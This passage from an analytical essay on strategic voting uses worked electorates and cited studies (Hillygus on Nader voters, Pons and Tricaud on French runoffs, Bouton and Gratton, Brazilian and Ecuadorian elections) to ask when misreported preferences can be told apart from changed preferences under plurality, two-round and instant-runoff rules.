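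In Electorate 1, sincere voting gives C 40 votes, A 31 and B 29. B beats C only if at least 12 of the 31 ABC voters switch to B, and with exactly 12 the totals are B 41, C 40 and A 19. One ABC voter's switch therefore changes the result only if 10 others also switch, turning B's defeat into a tie, or 11 others do, turning a tie into a win. Whether to desert A depends mostly on what the voter expects other A supporters to do.

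The 12 BAC voters also rank C last, and they could try to stop C by moving to A. Ten of them would be enough, since A would then have 41 votes. But if 12 ABC voters move to B while all 12 BAC voters move to A, the totals are again C 40, A 31 and B 29. C wins, although 24 people misreported their preferences to prevent it. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell this election from one in which everybody voted sincerely.

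A poll would help voters coordinate, though not necessarily on B. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) model voters who all see the same poll and revise their ballots at the same time. Each voter allows for a very small chance that any other ballot will change, and picks the best vote for the most likely cases in which their vote would affect the result. They prove that if there are three candidates, everyone starts by voting sincerely, and the second candidate leads the third by at least two votes, then after one poll every voter supports whichever of the top two they prefer and nobody wants to change their vote again.

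Electorate 1 narrowly meets that condition, because A leads B by 31 to 29. B's supporters therefore abandon B, and C beats A by 57 to 43, as it would in a runoff. The ABC voters would stay with A if they saw an accurate poll of sincere intentions.

If every voter instead expects a contest between B and C, the 31 ABC voters vote for B, who wins by 60 to 40. Myerson and Weber call such an outcome a voting equilibrium because voters act on their preferences and their perceptions of who is in contention, and the result justifies those perceptions. Electorate 1 has one equilibrium in which C beats A and another in which B beats C, so the same 100 people could elect C at one election and B at the next without changing their preferences.

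Voters responding to repeated polls do not always settle on a final vote. Weigel and colleagues describe a centrist who is narrowly third. Supporters of a hopeless fourth candidate switch to the centrist, while some of the centrist's own supporters give up and leave, so the next poll differs from what everyone expected. Weigel and colleagues also construct elections with only three candidates in which ballots cycle forever, and in some of these the winner alternates. The voters' utilities are fixed throughout, so a voter can switch candidates after every poll without changing preferences. However, such cycles require a near-tie in the first poll, which becomes rarer as the electorate grows if preferences are random.

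Real voters often coordinate badly. In *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2007) gives the example of the 1970 Senate election in New York, which the conservative James Buckley won with 2,288,190 votes. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 2,171,232 and 1,434,472 votes, together 61 percent of the total. If about one in twelve of Goodell's voters had switched to Ottinger, Buckley would have lost.

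Many earlier models predict that the weaker challenger will lose all support. Myatt argues that this prediction depends on voters having the same knowledge of who is ahead. In his model, each voter has only a private impression, based on their own preference and what they hear about other people's. If other voters respond strongly to such impressions, a small lead in popularity over the other challenger can bring either challenger level with the disliked front-runner. The two challengers are then about equally likely to tie with the front-runner, so p(AC) is close to p(BC), and an ABC voter has little reason to leave A. Myatt therefore expects only some voters to switch, and some of those to switch in the wrong direction, as in the exchange between the 12 ABC and 12 BAC voters. A voter who stays with a trailing favourite may therefore also be voting strategically.

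### Switches that strategy cannot explain

Under the same formula, strategy cannot explain an insincere vote when only A and B are standing, because such a vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

It cannot explain a vote for the least-liked candidate either. Compared with a vote for C, a vote for A is better by

p(AB)·(uA − uB) + 2·p(AC)·(uA − uC) + p(BC)·(uB − uC)

None of these terms can be negative, and the sum is zero only if the voter has no chance of affecting the result. Weigel and colleagues prove the same for any number of candidates in their model. If a voter who used to rank the candidates ABC votes for C under plurality, their preferences may well have changed.

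Strategy can almost never explain deserting a favourite who is one of the two front-runners, either. Since the voter gains more from A beating C than from B beating C, the condition for a compromise vote can hold only if B is more likely than A to tie with C, that is, if p(BC) is greater than p(AC). This is not so if A is in the lead or second to C, so in those cases no utilities consistent with the ordering ABC can justify a vote for B.

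There is an exception when B leads, A is second and C is a close third. Eggers and Vivyan find such a case in the Colne Valley constituency in 2010, for a voter who narrowly prefers the second-placed party to the leader and strongly dislikes the third. Suppose p(AB) is 0.004, p(BC) is 0.003 and p(AC) is 0.002, and B is worth 9.9 to the voter. The left side of the condition is then about 0.030 and the right side about 0.021, so the voter should switch from A to B to help defeat C. If B is worth only 6, the two sides are 0.018 and 0.052, and the voter should stay with A.

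The exception disappears when the two leaders are far ahead of everyone else, because C is then very unlikely to tie with either. In the model of Weigel and colleagues, the voter always supports the preferred leader if both leaders are at least three votes ahead of all the others, not counting the voter's own ballot.

A ballot is also informative when the voter expects a three-way dead heat. If the three pivot probabilities are equal, they cancel out of the condition, which reduces to uB > uA. A strategic voter then votes for B only if B is the favourite, so an observer who knows that the voter considered the three probabilities equal can read the vote as sincere.

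These conclusions rest on two assumptions. The first is that the voter cares only about who wins this election. Eggers and Vivyan mention a Labour supporter who votes Green in a safe Labour seat to push Labour to the left. This voter deserts a leading favourite strategically, but to influence the party's position rather than who wins the seat.

The second assumption is that the voter's beliefs are coherent, even if they are wrong. Someone who badly overestimates B's chances can still vote strategically on that belief. But a voter who is certain that A will win and votes for B to keep C out is acting on inconsistent beliefs.

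### Nader's supporters in 2000

Many voters had a reason to compromise in the 2000 US presidential election. Nearly every state awards all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes, so each state's election is roughly a separate plurality contest. In Florida, which decided the election, Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488 votes, and George W. Bush's certified lead over Al Gore was 537 votes.

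Hillygus (2007), in *The Dynamics of Voter Decision Making Among Minor-Party Supporters*, used a panel survey that questioned the same 29,000 people repeatedly during the campaign, so it recorded individual switches that national totals would not show. More than a thousand of them supported Nader at some point.

| Supported during the campaign | Voted Bush | Voted Gore | Voted Nader | Did not vote |
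|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 70.0% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 20.7% |
| Gore | 5.4% | 67.6% | 1.7% | 24.3% |
| Nader | 10.7% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.2% |

Fewer than three in ten of Nader's supporters voted for him. That alone does not show that the others acted strategically, because they could have learned more about Gore or Bush and come to prefer one of them. Hillygus therefore compared Nader supporters in safe states with those in competitive states, where a vote was more likely to decide between the two main candidates. She estimated how likely a supporter was to still support him at the next interview, holding other characteristics constant.

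For Democrats who supported Nader, that probability was 59 percent in safe states and 36 percent in competitive ones. For Republicans it fell from 66 to 38 percent, and for independents from 73 to 60 percent. In competitive states, supporters were 15.8 percentage points less likely to stay with Nader on election day than earlier in the campaign, while election day made no difference in safe states. Politically aware supporters were also more likely than others to leave him in competitive states, but not significantly so in safe ones. Theories in which voters gradually learn which candidate suits them predict the opposite, because well-informed people should have found their candidate early.

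Voters in competitive states also saw more campaigning, which could have changed their preferences. To check this, Hillygus looked only at the 24 states where Nader made no campaign appearance. Loyalty was still lower in the competitive states (52.6 percent) than in the others (62.9 percent). This controls for Nader's campaign but not for Gore's and Bush's, which concentrated on the competitive states.

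Voters' stated reasons are more direct evidence. Among Gore voters who had earlier supported Nader, 30 percent said they were voting against another candidate, compared with 13 percent of consistent Gore supporters. Of the Gore voters who had backed Nader at their previous interview, 41 percent did not consider Gore a strong leader, compared with 14 percent of his constant supporters. Gore had evidently failed to win over many of these former Nader supporters. Still, the other 70 percent gave a different main reason for their vote, such as the issues, though Hillygus notes that a strategic voter could also have given that answer.

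Strategy cannot account for all the movement. Even in safe states, where a strategic motive should have been weak, about 27 percent of independents who supported Nader had left him by the next interview, so some of them had probably changed their minds. The difference in defection rates between safe and competitive states is better evidence of strategy than the total number of defections.

### Voting to express support

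The pivot-probability model does not easily explain one part of this pattern. Only the ratios between tie probabilities matter, and even in Texas, which was safe for Bush, a tie between Gore and Bush was far more likely than any tie involving Nader. A voter who ranked the candidates Nader, Gore, Bush and cared only about the result should therefore have voted for Gore in Texas as well as in Florida.

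The difference makes sense if voters also value the act of supporting their favourite, which is known as expressive voting. Eggers and Vivyan represent this value as a benefit b that the voter receives only from a sincere vote. Leaving aside misperceptions, the voter compromises only if the expected gain from doing so exceeds b. In a safe state that gain is tiny, so even a small b keeps the voter with Nader. In a competitive state the gain is larger and may exceed b.

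With a benefit of this kind, the absolute size of the probabilities matters as well as their ratios. The estimate for the very close race in Oxford West and Abingdon was 8 in 100,000. If B and C were the leaders there, a vote for B would be worth at most 0.00008 × 6 = 0.00048 to the ABC voter, about one twenty-thousandth of the difference between a win for A and a win for C. A voter who places even a slight value on voting for A should therefore never compromise in a large election, yet many of Nader's supporters apparently did. Perhaps they overestimated the chance of a tie, or followed a rule of thumb once the race looked close.

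Hillygus also found signs of expressive voting among those who stayed. Nader supporters who thought neither Bush nor Gore a strong leader were 18 percentage points more likely than others to stay with him from one interview to the next. Those who cared about the environment were about 12 points more likely than others to move to Gore, although Nader was the Green candidate. This makes sense if they cared more about the next president's environmental policy than about showing support for the Greens.

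### French runoffs with a third candidate

Pons and Tricaud studied French elections in which the number of second-round candidates depended partly on luck. In French parliamentary and local elections, a third candidate may join the top two in the second round if at least 12.5 percent of registered citizens voted for them in the first. Whoever gets the most votes in the second round wins, so a second round with three candidates is a plurality election. It is held a week after voters have seen a full count of each candidate's support.

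Districts where the third candidate just passed the threshold should be similar, on average, to districts where the third candidate just missed it. Pons and Tricaud compared them to estimate the effect of the third candidate's presence without asking voters about their preferences. Their data cover 7,257 races, from parliamentary elections since 1978 and local elections in 2011 and 2015. Their estimates allow for candidates who qualified but withdrew.

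The third candidate's presence reduced the combined vote of the top two by 6.9 percent of registered citizens. It also raised the number of people voting for a candidate by 7.8 percent of registered citizens, because fewer people abstained or cast blank or spoiled ballots. The third candidate therefore received votes from nearly 15 percent of registered citizens, slightly more than the 12.5 percent needed to qualify. If everyone voted strategically, a third candidate with little chance of winning would attract few votes. Some of the third candidate's first-round supporters may have left and been replaced by voters whose first-round candidate had been eliminated, but there was no general shift to the top two.

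Pons and Tricaud distinguish two groups behind these numbers. "Loyal" supporters vote for the third candidate if they can and otherwise abstain or spoil their ballots. "Switchers" vote for the third candidate when present and for one of the top two otherwise. Call the third candidate A, the ideologically nearer of the top two B, and the other C. A switcher who ranks them ABC votes for B when only B and C stand, and for A when all three do. Both ballots are sincere, and they satisfy contraction consistency. A strategic voter with the same preferences who thought A had no chance would vote for B both times, so in these races it is the sincere voter whose ballot changes.

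The switchers often got a worse result. The third candidate's presence caused the nearer of the top two to lose in 19.2 percent of races. This figure is for races where the three candidates had different political orientations, the third stood to the left or right of both others, and the first-round results gave the third little chance of finishing in the top two. Most of the third candidate's supporters probably preferred the candidate they helped defeat to the winner. The 31 ABC voters in Electorate 1 do the same when they vote sincerely.

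Parties sometimes solved the problem for their voters. When the third candidate had the same political orientation as one of the top two, an agreement between their parties usually led the third to withdraw. Third candidates without such an agreement rarely withdrew, even though staying in made the politically closer of the top two less likely to win.

Some switchers may have voted strategically because they thought A could win. In a district with average turnout, a third candidate at the threshold had about 22 percent of the valid votes and would have looked much more viable than Nader, who polled between 3 and 7 percent during the 2000 campaign, according to Hillygus. But Pons and Tricaud find an equally strong effect in races where the first-round results made a win for A very unlikely. They argue that uncertainty about the result and concern for future elections cannot easily explain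 the pattern either, and conclude that many voters care more about expressing their preference than about helping the front-runner they dislike less. They infer these motives from vote totals, however, so they cannot rule out that a particular switcher was trying to build up a party for the next election.

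## Two-round runoffs: what the second vote reveals

A second round with only two candidates removes the usual reasons for misreporting preferences, because there is no third candidate to keep out and no later round to prepare for. A voter who cares only about the result therefore votes for the candidate they prefer, regardless of the polls.

People seem to make this choice well. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot session in which some participants voted only in the second round. Over 95 percent of the time, they chose the finalist whose victory would pay them more. The French and Canadian experiment described earlier gave a similar figure, 94 percent.

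The vote in the final is therefore good evidence of how a voter ranks the two finalists, and analysts can compare it with the first-round vote. A Rice Business article on Brazilian runoffs points out that it is also a real vote, whereas a poll records only an intention. But the final covers only one of the three pairs in a ranking of three candidates. Because the ballot is secret, analysts also can't match a person's two votes, so they must use totals or ask voters to report both. And some second rounds have three candidates, as in the French elections that Pons and Tricaud studied.

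### Two votes that send B to the final

When everyone in Electorate 1 votes sincerely, B misses the final by two votes, 29 to A's 31, and C wins. If two of the 31 ABC voters vote for B instead, the totals become C 40, B 31 and A 29. B then reaches the final and beats C by 60 to 40, which gives the two voters their second choice instead of their last.

Under plurality, 12 ABC voters had to switch to B to defeat C. In a runoff, two are enough because B only has to overtake A, and A's other 29 supporters can vote for B in the final. A's supporters also give up little by letting A drop out, since A would lose a final to C, or to B by 69 to 31.

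Real voters do not know these totals, so they have to weigh one possible final against another. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, value each final by the voter's expected utility from it. For the voter whose utilities are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, a final between A and C is worth 10q, where q is A's chance of beating C. A final between B and C is worth 6s, where s is B's chance of beating C. If C is sure of a place in the final and the other place is between A and B, a vote for B is better when

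6s > 10q

If B has a 90 percent chance against C, the left side is 5.4, and the voter should abandon A whenever A's chance against C is below 54 percent.

This condition does not depend on A's rank in the first-round polls. Strategy can almost never explain why a voter deserts a favourite who is in first or second place under plurality, but it can in a two-round election, because a candidate may have enough support to reach the second round but too little support among other voters to win it. For example, according to Bouton and Gratton, most polls in France in 2007 indicated that the centrist François Bayrou would beat any other candidate in the second round, but he finished behind Nicolas Sarkozy and Ségolène Royal in the first. A Royal supporter who mainly wanted to stop Sarkozy had a reason to vote for Bayrou, even though Royal was the stronger candidate in the first round.

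The second round does not expose this kind of misreport. In the final between B and C, the two ABC voters vote for B again, because they prefer B to C. Each has then voted for B in both rounds, as would a voter who always liked B best or one who switched from A to B before the first round. Only a final between A and B would show that they still prefer A. That final cannot happen in Electorate 1 while C's 40 supporters vote for C, because A and B would each need more than 40 of the remaining 60 votes to push C into third place. More generally, when A's supporters succeed in giving B the second place in the final by voting for B, A is eliminated, so the second round cannot show how they rank A against B.

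Some compromise votes are meant to prevent a final, and if they succeed there is no second vote to compare with the first. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Brasil de Fato described "tactical voting" for a candidate other than one's favourite to settle the contest in the first round. It reported that Ciro Gomes's campaign was losing supporters who wanted to vote for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva against the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, and that 68 percent of voters in one poll wanted a first-round result. For the ABC voter, an outright win for B is worth 6 and a final between B and C is worth 6s, so a vote that gives B a majority gains 6(1 − s).

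### Six votes for the worst candidate

Electorate 2 has 45 ABC voters, 10 BAC, 20 BCA and 25 CBA. Under sincere voting, A leads the first round with 45 votes but loses the final to B by 55 to 45. A would beat C in a final, so some of A's supporters can help A win by casting push-over votes for C in the first round to eliminate B.

| ABC voters who vote for C | First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
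| None | A 45, B 30, C 25 | B 55, A 45 | B |
| 6 | A 39, C 31, B 30 | A 55, C 45 | A |
| 16 | C 41, B 30, A 29 | B 75, C 25 | B |

If six A supporters vote for C in the first round, they get their first choice instead of their second. They choose C when A, B and C are running, then choose A over C a short time later, which violates contraction consistency. C is also the candidate they like least, and under plurality, strategy could never justify voting for that candidate. Their preference ordering is ABC throughout. In the first round they were choosing between a final against C, which A would win, and a final against B, which A would lose.

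The manoeuvre works only if voters get a fresh ballot for the final, because a single ranked ballot with C on top would still count for C. It is also risky. Take the voter with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. If B is certain to beat A, a final between them gives this voter 6, so getting C into the final instead of B is worthwhile only if A has more than a 60 percent chance of beating C. For a voter who values B at 9, that chance would have to be more than 90 percent.

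The six also cannot be confident that their number is right. If one CBA voter sees the danger and votes for B, the totals become A 39, B 31 and C 30, and B reaches the final instead of C. If too many A supporters vote as the six do, A drops out, as in the last row of the table.

Voting for C in the first round and then for A in the final does not prove that the first vote was a push-over. The voter may have wanted C to win at first and changed their mind before the final. Bouton and Gratton also mention research on voters who use the first round to tell candidates which policies they want. Such a voter could support C to send a message while wanting A to win. A voter who votes sincerely in both rounds and whose preferences stay the same cannot produce this pair of ballots.

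| First-round vote | Final | Second vote | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B against C | B | Sincere votes by an ABC voter |
| B | B against C | B | Sincere votes by a B supporter; a compromise by an A supporter; an earlier change from A to B |
| B | A against B | A | A compromise by an A supporter; a change from B to A between rounds |
| C | A against C | A | A push-over or a message by an A supporter; a change from C to A between rounds |

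The table leaves out mistakes, which could produce any of these pairs.

### Can push-over voting last?

Bouton and Gratton ask whether push-over voting could persist in a large election with three candidates. In their model, voters can rank the candidates in any order and with any strength of preference, and all of them vote strategically. They find no push-over votes in any voting equilibrium that would survive small errors in a poll.

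One first-round vote could change the result in several ways. In a large electorate, one of these is usually so much more likely than the others that voters can ignore the rest. If the most likely is that the front-runner falls one vote short of a majority, all the front-runner's supporters should vote for the front-runner. If a tie for second place is more likely, a vote for the front-runner is wasted, so all those supporters should vote for one of the opponents. But then the front-runner gets no votes and is no longer the front-runner.

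Some supporters stay loyal while others push over only if the two events are equally likely. In one of Bouton and Gratton's examples, this requires vote shares of 47.549 percent for the front-runner, 28 percent for the weak opponent and 24.451 percent for the strong one. If the strong opponent's share drops even slightly, a large fraction of the push-over voters go back to the front-runner. No opinion poll could give voters such precise information, though Bouton and Gratton accept that members of a small committee might have it.

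Push-over voting can survive if enough voters always vote for their favourite. In an example from Bouton and Gratton, only 11 percent of voters are strategic. If everyone votes sincerely, the front-runner gets 41 percent, the strong opponent 30 and the weak opponent 29, and the front-runner loses the final to the strong opponent by 53 to 47. When the strategic voters desert the front-runner, the front-runner still leads with 36.5 percent, but the weak opponent takes second place with 32.1 percent to the strong opponent's 31.4. The front-runner then wins the final by 55.5 to 44.5.

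The front-runner needs more than a third of the vote to stay in the lead, and if all their strategic supporters push over, only the sincere ones are left to provide it. This gives a necessary condition, with λ for the proportion of voters who are strategic and F for the proportion who rank the front-runner first:

(1 − λ) × F > 1/3

In Electorate 2, F is 0.45, so push-over voting could last only if fewer than about 26 percent of voters were strategic. Kawai and Watanabe's lowest estimate for Japan was 63.4 percent, which would require F to exceed 91.1 percent. A candidate that popular would win in the first round anyway. But Bouton and Gratton also cite work by Jörg Spenkuch that puts the lower bound at around 10 percent, which would require F to be only about 37 percent. So the condition is either impossible to meet in practice or fairly easy, depending on which estimate is right.

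Survey evidence is consistent with the theory. Bouton and Gratton report that André Blais found strategic voting in the 2002 French presidential election but no push-over votes, despite anecdotes about them. In another survey study, Bernard Dolez and Annie Laurent looked for respondents who planned to desert their party in the first round to help it in the second, and found none. A voter with mistaken beliefs could still cast a push-over vote, but the evidence so far gives little reason to assume one when a survey respondent reports voting for C and then for A.

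### Strategic votes in Brazil in 2018

Brazil's 2018 presidential election had thirteen candidates in the first round, which gave voters many opportunities to vote strategically. Agência Brasil's *Polls* (2018) put Bolsonaro at 31 percent shortly before the vote and Fernando Haddad at 21, well ahead of Gomes at 11 and Geraldo Alckmin at 8. Many people also had a candidate they wanted to keep out, with 44 percent saying they would "by no means" vote for Bolsonaro and 38 percent saying so of Haddad.

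Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters (2021), in *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, used a nationwide survey to look for four types of strategic vote. In a "weak-to-strong" vote, the familiar compromise vote, a voter leaves a weak favourite for a stronger candidate, as when a Gomes supporter votes for Haddad to stop Bolsonaro. In a "strong-to-weak" vote, which is not possible in a single-round election, a voter leaves a strong favourite for a weak candidate, as in a push-over.

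A voter's favourite and the candidate who receives the vote can each be strong or weak, so two other moves are possible. A voter may leave one strong candidate for another who would do better in the final, and Plutowski and colleagues note that supporters of leading candidates may have this reason to misreport their preferences. The two ABC voters in Electorate 1 did much the same when they left A, in second place, for B, only two votes behind. A move from one weak candidate to another would rarely affect who reaches the final.

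Plutowski and colleagues found weak-to-strong voting at about the rate other researchers had found in single-round elections elsewhere, but little evidence of other types of strategic voting. This suggests that most strategic voters in the first round consider who has a chance, as they would under plurality, and do not work out what would happen in each possible final.

They also found that voters' confidence in their own predictions of the result strongly predicted strategic voting, as did their ideological preferences. The first finding fits the idea that beliefs drive misreports. The second makes sense because the strength and direction of a voter's preferences help determine whether a misreport is worthwhile, so preferences and strategy are not always rival explanations for differences between voters.

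### Is the first-round vote more sincere than a plurality vote?

Duverger thought that a second round would free people to vote for their favourite in the first, because they could still unite against a disliked candidate later. If he was right, first-round votes mostly show voters' true first choices.

In Bouton and Gratton's model, voters can have reason to desert their favourite in the first round. Suppose everyone expects only B and C to receive votes. One of them will then almost certainly win outright, and an A supporter who prefers B to C should vote for B, to avoid a second round that C might win in an upset. An equilibrium of this kind exists for every pair of candidates, whatever the voters' preferences are. There may also be an equilibrium in which all three candidates get votes, but even there some people desert their favourite.

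In an example from Bouton and Gratton, the candidate who would beat both rivals head to head is the first choice of 35 percent of voters but gets only 19 percent of the vote. The 20 percent who rank this candidate first and the front-runner second all vote for the front-runner, because they expect the only other serious contender to be someone they like less. In *Strategic Voting under Plurality and Runoff Rules*, Niou (2001) concludes more favourably that strategic voting under a runoff ensures victory for a candidate who beats every rival. This happened in Electorate 1, when two A supporters helped B, but the voters in Bouton and Gratton's example fail to coordinate on such a candidate.

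Bouton and colleagues tested Duverger's idea in an experiment where they set the voters' preferences. Groups of 12 people voted in 60 elections between Green, Purple and Yellow. Before each election, a computer randomly assigned each person a favourite, with a 34 percent chance of Green, 22 percent of Purple and 44 percent of Yellow. Green and Purple supporters earned $11 if their favourite won, $8 if the other of those two won and $1 if Yellow won. A Purple supporter therefore had the same problem as the ABC voter, with a favourite who was likely to come third, an acceptable alternative and a candidate to keep out.

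Some groups used plurality and others a runoff. In the runoff, participants voted only in the first round, and the computer decided the second using probabilities that everyone knew in advance. Green and Purple each had a 76 percent chance of beating Yellow.

| Condition | Purple supporters' votes for Purple, plurality | Purple supporters' votes for Purple, runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green 34, Purple 22, Yellow 44 | 24% | 40% |
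| Green 43, Purple 13, Yellow 44 | 28% | 29% |
| As in the top row, but Yellow has a 1% chance in a final | not run | 67% |

Most Purple supporters voted for Green under either rule, except when Yellow was almost sure to lose a final. Hausladen, Hu and Levin (2024), in *Replicating “Run-off elections in the laboratory”*, rebuilt the data set from the raw files and confirmed the figures in the top two rows. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rules in the top row is 16.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.6 points, which is only weak evidence that the runoff made people vote more sincerely.

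The 2019 draft concluded that voters coordinated to a similar degree under runoff and plurality rules. The published version, *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2022), reports strong coordination under both, but stronger coordination under plurality in some cases.

The comparison between the top and bottom rows is the most useful for telling strategy from preference change. The payments and the distribution of supporters were the same, and only Yellow's chance in the second round differed. Votes for Purple rose from 40 to 67 percent. The payments fixed each voter's ranking of the candidates, so this rise did not require anyone's preferences to change.

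Even when Yellow had almost no chance in a final, 13 percent of participants consistently voted for Green when they were supposed to favour Purple. Bouton and colleagues suspect that these voters misunderstood the rule. They may have hoped to stop Yellow from winning a majority in the first round, but moving a vote from Purple to Green leaves Yellow's total unchanged. Their votes look like compromise votes and probably had the same motive, but could not have worked. The experiment cannot show whether people would cast push-over votes, because Yellow had the same chance against either opponent, so its supporters had nothing to gain by helping one of them reach the final.

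Surveys of real elections do not support Duverger either. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (Aguirre Fernández, 2025) compares presidential elections under the two rules. Its 2023 conference version, which covered 74,063 respondents in 51 elections across 20 countries from 1988 to 2021, found no less strategic desertion in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and if anything more. However, countries with different rules also differ in their parties and candidates.

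Single-country studies have produced mixed results. Bouton and colleagues cite Thomas Fujiwara's finding that runoffs in Brazil substantially reduced the combined vote share of the top two candidates, as Duverger would expect, and an Italian study by Massimo Bordignon and co-authors that found no such effect. A runoff may make voters more sincere in some places, but observers can't generally assume that first-round votes show voters' true preferences.

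### What can change between the rounds

Comparing the two votes assumes that the voter's ordering of the candidates stayed the same between rounds. Bouton and Gratton doubt that this always holds, since campaigning continues and new information about the candidates comes out. They treat this as one reason why the result of the second round is never certain beforehand. A scandal involving A, or an endorsement of C by a politician the voter trusts, might lead an ABC voter to prefer C to A. The first-round result, by contrast, mainly changes what voters expect, and expectations give them no reason to vote against the finalist they prefer.

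Keeping the pair of candidates fixed makes it possible to detect preference change. Suppose a voter tells a pollster that they would choose A over C in a final, then votes for C in that final. If both the answer and the vote were sincere and the voter cares only about the result, strategy can't explain the difference. The voter may have come to prefer C, may not have had a firm preference to begin with, or may have joined a bandwagon.

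The Brazilian Report noted that, in polls between the rounds of Brazil's 2022 election, the share of Gomes's first-round voters who planned to vote for Lula against Bolsonaro rose from 39 to 54 percent, while Bolsonaro's support among them fell. These voters could choose Lula after Gomes was eliminated without changing their preferences. But the finalists were the same in both polls, so the increase suggests that some voters changed their preference between Lula and Bolsonaro or formed one for the first time. Sampling error may account for part of the increase, since a poll contains few supporters of a minor candidate.

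Opinions can also shift quickly. In 2018, the proportion of Brazilians who ruled out voting for Haddad rose by 11 percentage points in less than two weeks, according to Agência Brasil. France leaves only a week between the rounds of its parliamentary elections, while Ecuador left nine weeks in 2025. A longer gap makes the second vote weaker evidence of what the voter wanted in the first round.

The effect of endorsements is uncertain. In the 2022 Brazilian poll, 77 percent of respondents said endorsements from prominent figures did not influence their vote, but people may not know or admit what influences them. In Ecuador, Luisa González and President Daniel Noboa tied in the first round with 44 percent each. *Ecuador News Round-Up No. 22*, from the US research institute CEPR, reports that González received a historic endorsement from the Indigenous movement before the runoff. Noboa won the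 runoff with 55 percent to her 44.

*Elections and plebiscites in Ecuador from 2023 to 2025* (2025) argues that González's first-round total already included many strategic votes from people who wanted to avoid splitting the vote. This could explain why she gained so little in the final, since fewer supporters of smaller candidates would have been left to join her. Early strategic voting would not explain the votes that CEPR reports she lost in some important regions, because someone who settled for her to stop Noboa would have voted for her again. Either some of her first-round voters had come to prefer Noboa, or they did not cast a valid vote in the final. Higher overall turnout does not rule out the second possibility, since new voters may have replaced those who stayed home.

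Unnoticed changes of preference can also distort estimates of strategic voting. Bouton and Gratton propose a method based on the front-runner's gain between rounds. In their model, strategic voters who prefer the front-runner to the runner-up already vote for the front-runner in the first round, so any gain in the final must come from sincere supporters of the eliminated candidate. If the front-runner goes from 44.3 to 52 percent, these sincere voters make up 7.7 percent of the electorate. They belong to the group that ranks the eliminated candidate first and the front-runner second, which cannot be larger than the front-runner's 52 percent in the final. At least 7.7/52, or 14.8 percent, of voters must therefore be sincere. But if 3 of the 7.7 points came from people who changed their minds after the first round, the minimum would be only 4.7/52, or about 9 percent.

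## Instant-runoff voting: reading a single ranked ballot

Instant-runoff voters submit one ranking, which is used in every round of the count. There is no second vote to compare it with, and a single ranking can't be inconsistent on its own. If a voter who prefers A ranks B first, an observer can detect the discrepancy only with other evidence, such as the same voter's choice of A in a two-way race against B.

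A ranking contains more information than a plurality vote. With three candidates, it shows which one the voter reports preferring in each pair: A or B, A or C, and B or C. A misreported ranking is false about some of these pairs and true about the rest, so it helps to know which ones a strategic voter has a reason to falsify.

### Two voters who rank B first

In Electorate 1, two of the 31 ABC voters can change the winner by writing BAC.

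| Ballots | First choices | Last round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | C 40, A 31, B 29 | C 57, A 43 | C |
| Two ABC voters write BAC | C 40, B 31, A 29 | B 60, C 40 | B |

The totals are the same as in a two-round election, but the ballots record different information. Two-round voters who chose B twice would not have shown how they rank A. These two voters falsely ranked B above A and truthfully ranked both above C. Pairwise comparisons based on the ballots will therefore show B ahead of A by 71 to 29 instead of 69 to 31, but will be correct for the other two pairs.

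The strategic voters' ballots look exactly like those of the 12 sincere BAC voters. A voter who used to prefer A but now prefers B would also write the same ranking.

Under plurality, an A supporter has a reason to vote for another candidate when A looks too weak to win. Under instant runoff, A's weakness can make this unnecessary. If A finishes last, an ABC ballot transfers to B at full value for the contest with C, so it has the same effect as a BAC ballot. The supporter is tempted to rank B first when A is strong enough to knock B out but too weak to beat C afterwards. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki describe such a case on the JOP Blog, in a summary of their article *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting* (2024). In their example, A and B are equally likely to reach the last round, but only B, perhaps as the centrist, has a chance of beating C there.

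If C is sure to survive the first elimination, the voter with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C compares the same two finals as in a two-round election, A against C and B against C. Ranking B first is the better choice when 6s > 10q, where s is B's chance of beating C and q is A's. If C might be eliminated first, the misreport is riskier than in a two-round election, because the BAC ballot would count for B in a final between A and B, while a two-round voter could switch back to A.

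In a two-round election, one reason to compromise on B is to spare B a risky second round. Instant-runoff voting removes that reason because voters have already submitted their rankings, so B gains nothing from reaching a majority early.

Polls can therefore help explain a move from ABC to BAC, though differently than under plurality. If the latest poll showed A just ahead of B but losing to C head to head, the move is consistent with strategy. If it showed A hopelessly behind, the voter gained nothing by moving B up, so a change of preference becomes a better explanation.

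A habit carried over from plurality voting also makes a ranked ballot harder to interpret. Dellis and Kröger (2024) ran a laboratory experiment to test the claim that instant runoff is so complex that people give up on strategy and vote sincerely. They found that complexity did impede strategic voting, but participants tended to fall back on a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely. A ranking that misstates the voter's preferences may therefore be an attempt at strategy that could not have worked.

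### Six voters who cannot return to A

Electorate 2 has 45 ABC voters, 10 BAC, 20 BCA and 25 CBA. In a two-round election, six A supporters could vote for C in the first round, keep B out of the final and then help A beat C. To try the same thing under instant runoff, they would have to rank the candidates CAB.

| Ballots | First choices | Last round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | A 45, B 30, C 25 | B 55, A 45 | B |
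| Six ABC voters write CAB | A 39, C 31, B 30 | C 51, A 49 | C |

The first step works, and B is eliminated. B's ballots split 10 and 20 between A and C. But the six ballots stay with C, because C is still in the race and ranked first on them. C wins by two votes, so the six voters have elected the candidate they like least.

No number of A supporters could reliably have elected A by ranking C first. If fewer than five do so, C still finishes behind B and drops out, and B wins as before. It takes six to lift C above B, but A would then lose the last round to C. With sincere ballots A would beat C by 55 to 45, and each supporter who ranks C first moves one vote from A to C, so A can lose only four and still win. If exactly five do so, B and C tie, and A wins only if B is eliminated and A then wins a second tie against C.

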